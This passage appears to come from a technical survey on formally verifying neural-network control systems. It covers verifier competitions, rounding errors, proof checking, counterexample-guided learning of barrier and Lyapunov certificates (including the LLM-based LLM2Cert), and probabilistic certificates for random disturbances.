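Every controller in the competition has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The two navigation controllers are the same size and do the same job, but CORA took 180 times as long on the one trained without regard to verification. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only on an initial set a hundredth as wide in each direction. Nobody has solved the docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear specification, since the spacecraft and its controller are fairly simple.

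Small errors accumulate as these tools step forward in time. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA could prove that it works only after shrinking the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each direction. Checking an invariant takes only one step from each state, so errors can't build up this way, but the check has to cover a much larger set of states.

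The 2026 edition used the same benchmarks and hardware as the 2025 edition, and Sasaki and colleagues found the list of solved problems essentially unchanged. The clearest gain was in speed. JuliaReach now needs 14 minutes for a double pendulum, down from 40.

### What rounding does to a proof

A verifier that reasons in exact arithmetic proves something about a network that computes in exact arithmetic. Real controllers round. Consider this network with one neuron:

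u = 10⁹ − max(0, x + 10⁹).

In exact arithmetic, the push u equals −x for every state that matters, so the closed loop takes x to 0.2·x, and an exact verifier correctly proves that |x| ≤ 3.75 is an invariant. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a billion are 64 apart, so for |x| < 32 the computer rounds x + 10⁹ to 10⁹ and the push is 0. The distance |x| then grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so a machine released at x = 2 is beyond 6 after seven steps.

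An attacker might choose such weights, though no engineer would. Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could exploit rounding errors to build networks for which a leading complete verifier gave badly wrong robustness results, and to hide a backdoor that the verifier did not detect. At about the same time, Jia and Rinard found inputs that refuted a complete verifier's results for an existing network that had not been designed to mislead it.

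The verifier's own arithmetic also introduces rounding errors. α,β-CROWN, for example, computes with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. The developers of PyRAT, which finished third in VNN-COMP 2026, say that its bounds account for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they don't say this about GPUs.

Rounding also makes it harder to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted one that met the constraints within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem being solved, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another "correctly" refuted it. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to meet its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample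 keeps its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that their reference run rounds as well, so the answer in borderline cases depends on the software.

As a precaution, an ICE loop could recompute every counterexample before passing it to the learner. CORA already does something similar when a simulated run violates the specification. It repeats the run with guaranteed enclosures, because simulation alone isn't sound.

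### Catching a verifier that is wrong

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A tool that gives a false proof therefore loses points only if somebody finds an input that refutes it.

Benchmarks differ in how likely they are to reveal an unsound verifier. The one for vision transformers leaves out most questions with known counterexamples, and its proposers warn that it may therefore miss unsound verifiers. The CIFAR100 image benchmark includes some of these questions by design, and they make up about 18 per cent of its total.

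SoundnessBench, part of the 2026 competition, tests verifiers on networks trained to contain counterexamples at known places and to hide them from the usual search methods. Any tool that claims a proof where a counterexample was planted is wrong, even if no other tool can find the counterexample. The SoundnessBench paper reports that the test exposed bugs in leading verifiers. The 2026 version contains 60 questions about two networks. Passing it is evidence of soundness, but the test misses any bug that these networks don't trigger.

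The competition entries show several ways a verifier can give a learner wrong results. A last-minute bug in the tool Agate made it return invalid counterexamples, which could eliminate correct invariants in an ICE loop. SobolBox may report a property as proved based on samples of a network's outputs. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound, so a loop that relied on them could accept a false invariant. Vibecheck, the runner-up, is a program its developers wrote with an AI coding tool over two months. A high rank shows that a verifier solves many problems and that few of its errors have been found, but it does not prove that the code is correct.

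One way to depend less on the code is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. In the case x ≥ 1 of the running example, a violation would need both

x ≤ 3.75 and 1.2·x − 1 > 3.75.

Multiplying the first inequality by 1.2 gives 1.2·x ≤ 4.5, which contradicts the second, 1.2·x > 4.75. A checker needs only the multiplier 1.2 to confirm this. By Farkas' lemma, every system of linear inequalities without a solution has such multipliers. A proof about a whole network is a tree of splits with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the splits cover all cases and redoes the sums in exact fractions. It doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof.

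Isac and colleagues added proof production to the Marabou verifier in 2022. On the ACAS Xu networks, it produced a proof in nearly all cases and slowed the verifier only slightly. The VNN-COMP scoring rules, by contrast, require evidence only for violations. Proof production would add modest overhead to an ICE loop, because only the final, accepted candidate needs a written proof. A rejected candidate comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the system for one step.

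A checked proof still assumes exact arithmetic, so the network with the billion in it would pass. To cover rounding, the verifier has to prove that the next state stays in the set even if the computed push is wrong by up to some amount e. For |x| ≤ 3.75 and the two-neuron controller, the next state is at most 3.5, so e can be as large as 0.25. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error in that controller's push is less than a millionth. In the network with the billion, the error can reach 32, so the stronger claim correctly fails. The candidate |x| ≤ 5 leaves no room for error, so a careful verifier should reject it even though it is correct in exact arithmetic.

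## What the learner proposes, and whether the loop ends

Neider avoided using neural networks as learners because a verifier can't easily reason about a network, and because a learner that tolerates errors on its examples can receive the same counterexample forever. Control researchers have nevertheless built learners that propose neural networks as certificates, and verifiers have accepted many of them. The researchers make the networks easier to verify by keeping them small or giving them a form that suits the verifier. Whether the same counterexample can still recur forever depends on how they train the network.

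### Training a network to be a certificate

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a certificate, the loss adds up the amounts by which sampled states violate the conditions. The simplest candidate for the machine with the limited push is B(x) = |x| − c, whose only weight is c. The initial state 2 contributes max(0, 2 − c) to the loss, and the unsafe state 6 contributes max(0, c − 6). If a state inside the set leads to y, it contributes max(0, |y| − c).

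With c = 5.5, the pair (5.5, 5.6) adds 0.1 to the loss. Raising c reduces this, so training moves c up to 5.6. Lowering c slightly would also remove the violation, since 5.5 would then be outside the set, but following the slope of the loss only raises c. Further counterexamples drive c higher, until the pair (5.864, 6.0368) would require it to pass 6. There the penalty for including the unsafe state offsets the reduction in loss from raising c, and training stops with a loss of about 0.04, although every c from 2 to 5 has a loss of 0. An ICE learner avoids this problem because it also considers leaving out the first state of a pair. A network with many weights has more ways to avoid it but can still get stuck, so researchers often repeat the training from different random weights.

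Peruffo and colleagues ran into two other problems with such losses in continuous time. Training stopped as soon as the samples met the conditions, so the candidates only just met them and the verifier easily refuted them. They therefore added a small reward for meeting a condition by a margin, and capped it so that training would not improve one condition at the expense of the others. The second problem concerned the slope condition, which applies only where B = 0. A random sample almost never lies exactly there, so they applied the condition in a belt around the boundary. Training then often reduced the loss by moving the belt to where there were no samples. They solved this by rewarding samples in the belt where B falls and no longer penalising those where it rises.

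Under this solution, a counterexample at which B rises adds nothing to the loss, so the next candidate may fail at the same state, which ICE does not allow. Neider's second objection therefore applies to this loop in principle, even if the loop is fast in practice.

Peruffo and colleagues answered the first objection by changing the neurons. Their neurons compute powers of weighted sums instead of max(0, z), so the network multiplies out to a polynomial that an SMT solver can handle. Plain ReLUs would not have worked anyway, because B must be differentiable everywhere.

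### A spacecraft and its certificate

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied a loop of this kind to a small spacecraft that has to dock with another one. The state consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The spacecraft must reach a square around its target without ever leaving a permitted area or breaking a speed limit that gets stricter as it approaches. A single function V proves both requirements, given two thresholds β < α and a small number ε > 0:

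- Start: V ≤ β at every initial state.
- Separation: V ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- Step: from every state outside the goal with V ≤ β, one step lowers V by at least ε.

The step condition keeps V at or below β, so the spacecraft can't reach an unsafe state. If V has a lower bound, it can't keep falling by ε forever, so the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal.

The controller has two layers of 20 ReLUs and the certificate two layers of 30. The loop works as follows:

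1. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, produces a first controller without regard to any certificate.
2. The learner samples states and adjusts the weights of both networks until the loss on the samples is exactly 0.
3. Marabou, the verifier that splits a network into linear cases, searches all states for a violation. If there is none, the proof is complete.
4. If Marabou finds a violation, the learner samples states near it, adds them to the training set and goes back to step 2.

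Training each candidate to a loss of exactly 0 before verifying it addresses Neider's second objection. Every candidate that reaches the verifier then fits all the examples, so a counterexample can't recur once it is in the training set. But the learner may never produce another candidate, because training isn't guaranteed to reach a loss of 0.

Mandal and colleagues add nearby states in step 4 because a network might otherwise learn an exception for a single point and stay wrong around it. For the same reason, they make the weight adjustments 50 times smaller after the first round.

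They also made the learner's task easier with a filter. A few lines of code check whether a state is unsafe or in the goal, and if so return a fixed value for V (1.2 or −10, respectively) without running the network. This guarantees the separation condition, so the network has to learn only the other two. The loop was tested with and without the filter on five starting squares, with five trials per square and up to 12 hours per trial. Without the filter, it succeeded in one of 25 trials. With the filter, it succeeded in all five trials for starting positions within 2 metres of the target in each direction, in two of five for 3 metres, and in none for 4 or 5.

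To cover larger areas, Mandal and colleagues built chains of controllers. The first controller and its certificate cover a small square. The second pair covers a larger square, and its controller only has to bring the spacecraft to a state where the first certificate applies. A simple rule determines which controller is active.

| Starting square, distance in each direction | Certificates in the chain | Successful trials | Mean time |
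|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 h |
| 3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 h |
| 3 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 2.6 h |
| 5 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 3.0 h |
| 7 m | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.8 h |
| 11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.7 h |

The times for chains include the earlier stages but count only the fastest of the five trials at each stage, so the total computing time was much longer. No loop in the table needed more than ten rounds, and a typical round took tens of minutes.

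The resulting guarantee is exact for safety but gives only a loose bound on docking time. V must decrease by at least ε = 10⁻⁷ per step, so if it starts at 1 and never goes below −10, the proof allows up to 110 million steps before docking. Simulated spacecraft with similar controllers needed about 50 steps. Such a small ε also leaves little room for rounding errors.

No tool in the ARCH-COMP competition solved a similar docking problem, in which the controller is fixed and has 512 hidden neurons. Mandal and colleagues could choose a controller with 40 hidden neurons and train it until a proof existed. They also replaced the curved speed limit with a stricter, piecewise-linear one.

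### When the controller changes too

Step 2 of the loop changes the controller as well as the certificate, so each round verifies a different system. In the running example, the candidate |x| ≤ 5.5 failed because a push of 1 could not hold the machine at 5.5. A learner that can change only the certificate has to choose a different set, but one that can also change the controller might raise the maximum push to 1.1. Then 1.2·5.5 − 1.1 = 5.5, so |x| ≤ 5.5 becomes an invariant.

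If the real motor can't push harder than 1, a proof that relies on a stronger push doesn't apply to the real machine. The model must therefore include the motor's limit, so that training can't remove it. Mandal and colleagues do this by clipping each thrust to between −1 and 1 newton before it acts on the spacecraft.

A new controller also invalidates old implication pairs, as retraining did in the earlier example with the stronger motor. The learner avoids this problem by storing only the first state of each pair and computing the next state with the current controller whenever it evaluates the loss.

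Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce a safe controller. Mandal and colleagues simulated controller networks of several sizes from 4,000 random starts each. Those with at least eight neurons per layer docked almost every time, but the share of safe runs was 30 per cent with two layers of 16 neurons, 5 per cent with two layers of 32 and 100 per cent with two layers of 64. No certificate exists for an unsafe controller, so a learner that can change only the certificate cannot succeed. Training the controller and certificate networks together gives the learner a way to repair the controller.

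The opposite danger is a controller that is safe but does its job badly. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a controller with five hidden neurons and a barrier certificate with ten for a car that has to follow a straight path. They trained on a grid of 65,536 states, so they didn't have to simulate any journeys, and checked the result with an SMT solver. They found that controllers trained this way usually respected the safety limits but could perform poorly in other respects, such as stability. A barrier certificate doesn't require the car to get any closer to the path, so they added a term for stability to the loss. Mandal and colleagues' certificate already includes progress towards the goal.

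Abate distinguishes this joint training from control barrier functions and similar certificates, which require the machine to compute a suitable input as it runs, usually by solving an optimisation problem at each step. Joint training produces the controller and the proof in advance, but the proof applies only to that controller.

### Fossil, and training on whole sets

Abate, Peruffo and others turned their counterexample loop into a tool called Fossil in 2021. Fossil 2.0, released in 2024, handles more kinds of specification and can train controllers along with certificates.

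*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) compares Fossil with a method that has no separate verifier. The method's loss measures violations over whole sets of states instead of single samples. At each training step, the program encloses the values that B can take on the initial and unsafe states. It also covers the boundary B = 0 with small flat-sided sets and encloses the rate of change of B on each. The loss is computed from the worst values in these enclosures. If it reaches 0, training ends with a proof that no state can violate a condition.

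An enclosure can be too loose, however. In the running example, plain intervals gave an upper bound of 5.25 on the next state for states from 2 to 3.75. A set-based loss would therefore assign a violation of 1.5 to the invariant |x| ≤ 3.75, even though it is correct. With such a loss, the learner searches for a certificate that the enclosures can prove, and not every correct certificate can be proved this way. But from the start of training, the loss also gives the learner information about states between the samples.

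Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 systems in continuous time, with two to nine state variables and ten random starts each. The systems have no separate controller network. These are some of the results, with PRoTECT, the tool that uses sums of squares, for comparison:

| System | State variables | Set-based training | Fossil | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo, 4 variables | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 0.8 s |
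| Peruffo, 6 variables | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (7 of 10 succeeded) | 7.7 s |
| Peruffo, 8 variables | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (8 of 10) | 67.8 s |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 16.9 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | not supported |
| Ratschan, 9 variables | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | not supported |

Set-based training succeeded in all 130 runs. Fossil was faster on four of the 13 systems in the paper's own table, and almost 200 times as fast on the one called Exponential, although the paper calls it "consistently slower". The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Fossil's first candidate passed in every run on the Ratschan systems, whether they had three variables or nine, but it needed 17 rounds on average on the Peruffo system with eight variables.

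The perfect success rate depends on choosing a network and enclosures that suit each system. In a separate test, Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried 12 combinations of the two on each of three systems. For Exponential, eight combinations never succeeded, and the best succeeded in nine runs out of ten. For the Peruffo system with four variables, the deepest network succeeded in at most half of its runs, while the simplest always succeeded. The simplest network has no nonlinear layer, so its boundary is flat, which suggests that this system is easy.

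Removing the separate verifier also prevents repeated counterexamples, but training may still never reach a loss of 0. In the test of the 12 combinations, runs that had not succeeded after 10,000 passes counted as failures.

### A simple controller on standby

A designer can also leave the neural controller unverified and put a simple, verified controller beside it. Zhu and colleagues took this approach in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A counterexample-guided search looks for a short program that roughly imitates the network, together with an inductive invariant for the plant under that program. While the machine runs, a monitor predicts the state that the network's next action would lead to. If that state is outside the invariant, the monitor uses the program's action instead.

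For the machine in the running example, the program could be the limited push, with the invariant |x| ≤ 3.75. Suppose a large network controls the machine, which is at 3.6, and proposes a push of −0.4. The next state would be 1.2·3.6 − 0.4 = 3.92, which is outside the invariant, so the monitor substitutes a push of −1 and the machine moves to 3.32. The next state is inside the invariant whatever the network proposes, so the size of the network makes no difference to the proof. Another advantage, Zhao and colleagues point out, is that verification methods for ordinary software apply to such a program.

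The proof now depends on the monitor, which must have the correct current state and predict the next one correctly. A small invariant can also reduce the network's performance, because the monitor then intervenes often. With |x| ≤ 2, which is also an invariant, the monitor would reject any action that takes |x| above 2, including many harmless ones.

### Language models as learners

A neural network can propose a certificate that isn't itself a network. In LLM2Cert, by Cao and colleagues, a large language model reads a description of the plant and the specification, then writes a formula for the certificate, and for the controller if there is one to design. The formula is usually short enough for a verifier to handle, so Neider's first objection doesn't apply.

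A program turns each certificate condition into a separate statement to prove. It first tests the statements on sampled states, which rejects many bad candidates. The remaining statements go to SMT solvers, with a limit of 30 seconds each, or to Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. A language model writes the Lean proofs and revises them when Lean reports an error. If a candidate fails or remains unproved, the model that proposed it receives the counterexamples or error messages and proposes another, up to five in all.

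One of the paper's examples has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and a law of motion that contains a cosine. The model proposed the barrier certificate B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with the safe states where B ≥ 0, so the invariant is a disc of radius 1. SMT solvers quickly proved that the controller respects its limits and that B separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. The remaining condition was that B rises everywhere on the edge of the disc. The only solver that could process this condition ran out of time, so the condition was passed to Lean. The third proof attempt succeeded by splitting B's rate of change into parts. On the edge, the controller contributes at least 1, the cosine term can't be negative, and the other term is at least −0.7, so B rises at a rate of at least 0.3.

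If LLM2Cert accepts a formula, the formula satisfies the exact conditions for the stated model, without a numerical tolerance. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that these conditions imply safety or stability. Neither language model has to be reliable for this guarantee to hold. The model that writes proofs can't alter the statement it is proving, and an audit rejects proofs that have gaps or add axioms. But SMT solvers, rather than Lean's kernel, settled 253 of the 296 statements behind the accepted certificates, so the guarantee also depends on those solvers being free of bugs.

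Cao and colleagues tested the system on 105 problems and got these results:

| | From earlier papers | Extended versions | New systems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 80 | 11 | 14 | 105 |
| Proved with one proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Proved with SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Proved with Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Proved by the full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

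In 63 of the 81 successes, the first proposal was proved on the first attempt. Counterexamples therefore matter less here than in ICE, where they are the learner's only information about the system. The success rate was 82 per cent on problems from earlier papers and 57 per cent on new ones. Some of the published certificates may have been in the language model's training data, but the new systems also have more variables, so the difference in success rates doesn't measure the effect of memorization.

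Fossil 2.0 found certificates for eight of the 49 problems it supports, and five of these also passed under the exact conditions. LLM2Cert solved 38 of the 49. Fossil's results in Kranzlmüller and colleagues' study look very different, but the two sets of problems have little in common. That study covered only barrier certificates, and several of its problems came from papers about tools like Fossil. The LLM2Cert problems include stability and other tasks, and the exact conditions rule out common shortcuts such as ignoring a small region around the target. Abate is an author of both Fossil and LLM2Cert, so the comparison is not between rivals. The older methods solved two problems that LLM2Cert could not.

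A language model isn't a consistent learner in the ICE sense, because it receives the counterexamples as text and its next formula doesn't have to fit them. The loop ends because it is limited to five proposals and 40 minutes per problem, not because of any theorem.

### When the number of rounds has a limit

For some learners, a theorem does limit the number of rounds. Neider describes one that uses the classical elimination algorithm. It works from a fixed, finite list of predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the state such as "speed ≤ 3", and it may propose any combination of them joined by "and". It starts with all the predicates, which gives the smallest set it can express. When the verifier returns a state that must be in the set, the learner deletes every predicate that excludes that state. The verifier may also return a pair (x, y), which means that any set containing x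 must also contain y, where x is inside the current set and y is outside. The current set is the smallest that fits the examples so far, so every larger candidate also contains x and must therefore contain y. The learner then deletes the predicates that exclude y.

For the machine with the limited push, the learner starts with the six predicates x ≤ 1, x ≤ 3, x ≤ 5, x ≥ −1, x ≥ −3 and x ≥ −5. Its first candidate is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The initial state 2 removes x ≤ 1, and the initial state −2 removes x ≥ −1. The third candidate, −3 ≤ x ≤ 3, is an invariant.

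Every refuted candidate eliminates at least one predicate, so with 1,000 predicates the search takes at most about 1,000 rounds, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If the learner has no candidates left, no combination works. Neider and others developed a variant called Sorcar, which uses the unsafe states and favors combinations with fewer predicates, but needs at most twice as many rounds. Both bounds hold whether the states are whole numbers or real ones. They assume that the verifier can prove or refute every candidate and that the system moves in discrete steps, since continuous motion has no pairs of successive states.

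The guarantee disappears when the learner may choose any real number as a threshold. A learner that keeps halving its distance from 5, with thresholds 5.5, 5.25, 5.125 and so on, never reaches a valid one. Honesty and progress still hold, because every pair it receives, such as (5.125, 5.15), is true and refutes the current candidate. Consistency holds too, because every candidate fits the earlier pairs. On a real computer, the search ends only because of rounding. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the 22nd candidate rounds to exactly 5, which an exact verifier accepts.

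One remedy is to make the learner satisfy each example by a margin. With a margin of 0.1, the pair (5.5, 5.6) requires c to be at most 5.4 or at least 5.7. The halving learner can still try 5.25 and 5.125. The pair (5.125, 5.15) then forces c down to 5.025 or lower, and (5.025, 5.03) forces it down to 4.925, which passes. In general, each new candidate is at least 0.1 away from every refuted one, so only about forty fit between 2 and 6.

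This remedy assumes that some invariant also holds with some margin. If the machine could start anywhere up to 4.95, only thresholds from 4.95 to 5 would be valid. A learner with a margin of 0.1 would miss them all and report failure on a safe system.

A similar argument applies to neural certificates if the states lie in a bounded region. Suppose training satisfies a condition with a margin of at least m at every sample, and its value changes by at most L per unit of distance for every network the learner may propose. Then no new counterexample can lie within m/L of an earlier sample, so the region has room for only finitely many. This limit can be too large to be useful. With m = 10⁻⁴, L = 1 and four state variables that each range over 10 units, it is around 10²⁰.

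Mandal and colleagues use margins of about 10⁻⁴, and even this enormous limit doesn't apply to their loop, because their loss ignores the step condition at any sample where V is even slightly above β. A state very close to that sample may still have V ≤ β and violate the condition.

**Cutting planes.** The bound is much better if B is a weighted sum of fixed functions and the learner uses the convex condition B(f(x)) ≤ B(x). Each counterexample then gives one linear inequality on the weights. Every valid choice of weights satisfies this inequality and the refuted candidate violates it, so the inequality cuts away some of the remaining weights. The halving learner made slow progress because it kept choosing candidates near the edge of what was left. If the learner instead proposes the centre of gravity of the remaining weights, a theorem by Grünbaum guarantees that each cut removes at least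 37 per cent of their volume.

Suppose there are ten weights between −1 and 1, and the valid choices include a whole cube with sides of 0.01. After 116 cuts at the centre of gravity, the remaining volume would be smaller than that cube, which is impossible because no cut removes a valid choice. The loop therefore ends by the 116th candidate. Trying every point on a grid with the same spacing could take about 10²³ candidates.

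The centre of gravity is hard to compute exactly when there are many weights, so practical methods use other centres. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses the analytic centre, with mixed-integer programming as the verifier. It proves that the loop finds a Lyapunov function after finitely many rounds if the set of valid weights has nonzero volume. The systems have ReLU controllers, but the certificate is not a neural network. The proof doesn't extend to training all the weights of a neural certificate, because weights in successive layers multiply each other, which makes the constraints nonlinear.

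The cutting-plane bound also holds only if a valid certificate of the chosen form exists. The running example has none of the form a·|x| − b, so even the best learner can only establish that no such certificate exists. Since no algorithm can decide the safety of every neural-network control system, no choice of learner can remove assumptions of this kind altogether.

### What a timeout shows

A loop can stop without a proof for several reasons, and they justify different conclusions:

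| What happened | What follows |
|---|---|
| The verifier found a true counterexample | this candidate is wrong |
| The verifier ran out of time | nothing about the candidate |
| The learner proved that no candidate fits the examples | its class contains no certificate for the conditions it used |
| Training stopped with a loss above 0 | nothing about other weights |
| The whole loop ran out of time | nothing about the system's safety |
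| A chain of true steps leads from an initial state to an unsafe one | the system is unsafe |

Tuncali and colleagues built these distinctions into their loop for a car steered by a neural network. Their learner is a linear program that fits the coefficients of a quadratic function to simulated journeys, and dReal checks the result. If the linear program has no solution or the loop reaches its limit on rounds, the procedure ends "with no conclusions". The lack of a solution does mean that no function of the chosen form decreases along all the simulated journeys, but the car may still be safe. A simple learner can also deal with a large controller, because only the verifier has to analyze the controller. Tuncali and colleagues verified networks with up to a thousand neurons this way.

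LLM2Cert shows that a verifier's timeout may be weak evidence that a certificate is wrong. Cao and colleagues gave the SMT solvers alone the 81 certificates that the full system had proved correct. The solvers confirmed 58 with 30 seconds per statement and 59 with 15 minutes. The other 22 all belonged to systems whose laws of motion or certificates are not polynomial. Giving the same method thirty times as long can therefore help very little, even where a different method succeeds. Because the test included only correct certificates, it can't show how often an unresolved candidate is wrong.

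## Systems whose dynamics are random, unknown or wrongly modelled

Every proof so far relies on an exact model of which state follows which. Engineers never have such a model of a real machine, because wind, friction and worn parts alter its motion. Abate separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more measurements can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the system itself, such as gusts of wind, which no amount of data removes. How much of the ICE loop still works depends on whether engineers know a limit on the error, know its probability distribution, or have only a record of past runs.

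### An error with a known limit

Let something disturb the machine with the limited push at every step:

next x = 1.2·x − clip(x, −1, 1) + w,

where w can be any number between −0.3 and 0.3. The set |x| ≤ 3.75, which is an invariant of the undisturbed machine, now fails. From x = 3.75 the undisturbed step leads to 3.5, and a disturbance of 0.3 takes the machine to 3.8. The set |x| ≤ 3.5 passes, because its largest next state is 1.2·3.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 3.5.

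The only change the ICE loop needs is that the verifier now searches for a state and a disturbance together. For the failed candidate, it returns the pair (3.75, 3.8). This pair doesn't rule out any valid invariant, because any set that the disturbed machine can never leave must contain 3.8 if it contains 3.75. A single state can now begin many pairs, but the learner treats each pair as before.

An invariant's margin is the smallest distance between the set's edge and any next state that the model allows from inside the set. An invariant with margin e is also an invariant of every system whose next state differs from the model's by at most e, so differences this small don't require a new search. They can have any cause, such as wind, a rounding error or a wrong number in the model. For |x| ≤ c with c between 1 and 5, the margin is c − (1.2c − 1) = 1 − 0.2c.

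| c | Margin | Largest true growth factor covered (the model has 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.3 | 1.28 |
| 3.75 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.2 |

An engineer who distrusts the model should therefore prefer the smallest set here, although a learner that looks for the largest set would never propose it. No interval works for disturbances above 0.6, and the machine can actually become unsafe. For example, a steady outward disturbance of 0.7 takes it from 2 to beyond 6 in 13 steps.

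The limit on the disturbance is an assumption. If it is too low, the proof doesn't apply to the real machine. Setting it too high makes the verifier dishonest in the ICE sense, because it can reject a valid invariant. For example, |x| ≤ 4 is an invariant when the true limit is 0.2, but a verifier that assumes 0.3 rejects it with the pair (4, 4.1). Too high a limit can keep the engineers from getting a proof, but it can't give them a false one.

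### Disturbances that follow a distribution

Many disturbances have no useful limit. If w follows a normal distribution, the machine can jump from any state to any other in one step, so the only set it can never leave is the set of all states. Even where a limit exists, worst-case reasoning can be too pessimistic. If w is 0.7 or −0.7 with equal probability, the sequence of 13 outward pushes has a probability of only 1 in 8,192, but no proof can cover every run because that sequence is still possible.

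The question then becomes how likely the machine is to stay safe. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, answer it with a function that falls on average. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a function V of the state with four properties, for a chosen probability p below 1 and some fixed ε > 0:

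- V is never negative.
- Start: V ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- Separation: V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Step: from every state outside the target with V ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is lower than the present one by at least ε.

If such a V exists, the system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least p.

To prove the bound, let L = 1/(1 − p) and suppose each run stops as soon as it reaches the target or V reaches L. Since V falls on average, its expected value when the run stops is at most its starting value, which is at most 1. Let q be the probability that the run stops because V reached L. V is at least L in those cases and never negative in the others, so its expected value is at least q·L. Hence q·L ≤ 1, so q ≤ 1 − p. As with the spacecraft's certificate, the fixed ε guarantees that runs stop, here after at most 1/ε steps on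 average.

For the machine with pushes of ±0.7 and the target |x| ≤ 1, one candidate is V(x) = x⁴/16. It equals 1 at the edge of the initial states (x = 2) and 81 at the edge of the unsafe ones (x = 6). From x = 4, where V = 16, the machine moves to 4.5, where V is about 25.6, or to 3.1, where V is about 5.8, so V falls to 15.7 on average. It also falls on average from all other distances between 1 and 4, by at least 0.04 per step. So L can be 16, and the machine reaches its target safely with probability at least 15/16, or 93.75 per cent. It then stays safe forever, because |x| ≤ 1 is an ordinary invariant even with these pushes. From any state in the target, |x| after the next step is at most 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9.

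The function x²/4 also meets the conditions, but only up to a distance of about 4.7, and with the same cut-off at 4 it guarantees only 75 per cent. Both bounds are loose, since a machine that starts at 2 fails with a probability of at most 1 in 32. It can become unsafe only if its first five pushes all go outwards, because an inward push at any of those moments brings it to a distance below 1.5, from where it always reaches the target. A certificate of this kind proves a lower limit on safety, and another certificate for the same machine may prove a much higher one.

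An implication pair doesn't constrain the certificate when the dynamics are random. The step from 4 to 4.5 raises V from 16 to well above it, yet V is a correct certificate. A counterexample is now a single state at which the average of V over the next states doesn't fall enough. To use it, the learner also needs the probability of each next state.

### Training against an average

*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that train a controller and a certificate together for random systems. In one such method, by Žikelić and colleagues, the controller and the certificate each have two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs. As in the spacecraft loop, reinforcement learning produces a first controller and the learner then adjusts both networks. But here the loss contains averages,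 which the learner estimates from sampled disturbances.

The verifier can't rely on such estimates, and nobody has a formula for the exact average of a neural network over a distribution. It therefore divides the range of disturbances into cells, computes an upper bound on V in each cell with interval arithmetic, and multiplies each bound by the probability of its cell. The sum of these products is at least the true average.

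This calculation covers only one of infinitely many states. The verifier therefore repeats it at the points of a grid, spaced so that every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and requires an extra margin at each point. L_V, L_f and L_π bound how fast the certificate V, the plant and the controller can change per unit of distance. Moving from a grid point to a neighbouring state changes V there by at most L_V·τ. It also changes V at the next state by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, because the controller's response changes with the state. If V falls on average by more than the sum of these two amounts at every grid point, it falls on average at every state in between.

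A grid point can fail this stricter test even when the certificate is correct, so the learner may receive a false counterexample. The loop reduces this problem by refining the grid each round, which shrinks the extra margin. The loss also penalises steep networks, because they need a larger margin.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three simulated tasks with a three-hour limit. For comparison, they adapted an older type of certificate that proves only that the system reaches its target, and derived a safety probability from it.

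| Task | Probability proved | With the older certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with a limited push, two variables | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | no result |

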